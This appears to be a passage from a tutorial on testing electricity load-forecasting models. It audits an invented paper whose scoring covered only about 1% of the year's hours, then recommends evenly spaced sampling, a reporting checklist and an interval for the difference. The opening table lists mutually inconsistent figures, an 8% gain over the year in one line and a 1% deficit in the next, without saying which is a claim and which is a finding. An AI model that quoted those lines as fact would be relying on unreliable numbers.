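| 0 | The model has an RMSE of 210 MW. |
| 1 | It has an RMSE of 210 MW on 1.1% of the year. |
| 2 | Those hours cover four mild working days and a few hours of a fifth. |
| 3 | The reference's error on them is about half its full-year error. |
| 4 | The model beats last week's values by 16% on those hours. |
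| 5 | It seems to beat them by 8% over the year. |
| 6 | It is 1% worse than last week's values over the full year. |

Without an interval for the difference, a 1% deficit is too small to show that the network is worse than the weekly copy. The reviewer can say that the paper hasn't shown an improvement, and can ask for the full-year result with the reference beside it. If the model is pretrained, the reviewer should also ask when its training data end.

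The audit doesn't show that the authors meant to mislead. They may have scored 100 hours because each forecast was slow, and they may have copied the loader from an older project.

### A short form for small tests

An author who can run only about 100 forecasts can design a much better test than the one in the invented paper. Scoring every 89th hour, from a random start within the first 89, gives 98 or 99 points spread over the whole year. Because 89 has no common factor with 168, the number of hours in a week, each point falls on a different hour of the week. The author can also add points on days when a warning known in advance, such as a storm forecast, suggests difficulty, provided the average is corrected for the extra points.

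The author should then report five things:

- the number of points scored, the number available and the rule for choosing them;
- the first and last date;
- the errors of the model and the reference on those points;
- the reference's error on all available points, which takes almost no computation;
- an interval for the difference, and any other versions of the test that the author tried.

For the invented region, the report could read: "We scored 99 of the 8,760 hours in 2025, taking every 89th hour from a random start that we fixed before testing. The model's RMSE was 471 MW. The reference forecast, which repeats the value from the same hour one week earlier, had an RMSE of 466 MW on those 99 hours and 479 MW over all hours. We tried no other test design." The report would then give the interval.

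A test of this size can detect only large gains. If the difference in squared error between the two forecasts has a standard deviation equal to the reference's MSE, the standard error of the mean difference over 99 independent points is 10% of that MSE. For the gain to be significant, the model's MSE would have to be about 20% lower than the reference's, which is equivalent to an RMSE about 11% lower.

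Authors who want to compare models across many datasets on a small budget can use *fev-bench-mini*, which contains 20 of the 100 *fev-bench* tasks. Shchur and colleagues report that it ranks models in roughly the same order as the full set, and recommend it for developing models and testing their components. With so few tasks, it can't reliably rank models whose results are close on the full benchmark.
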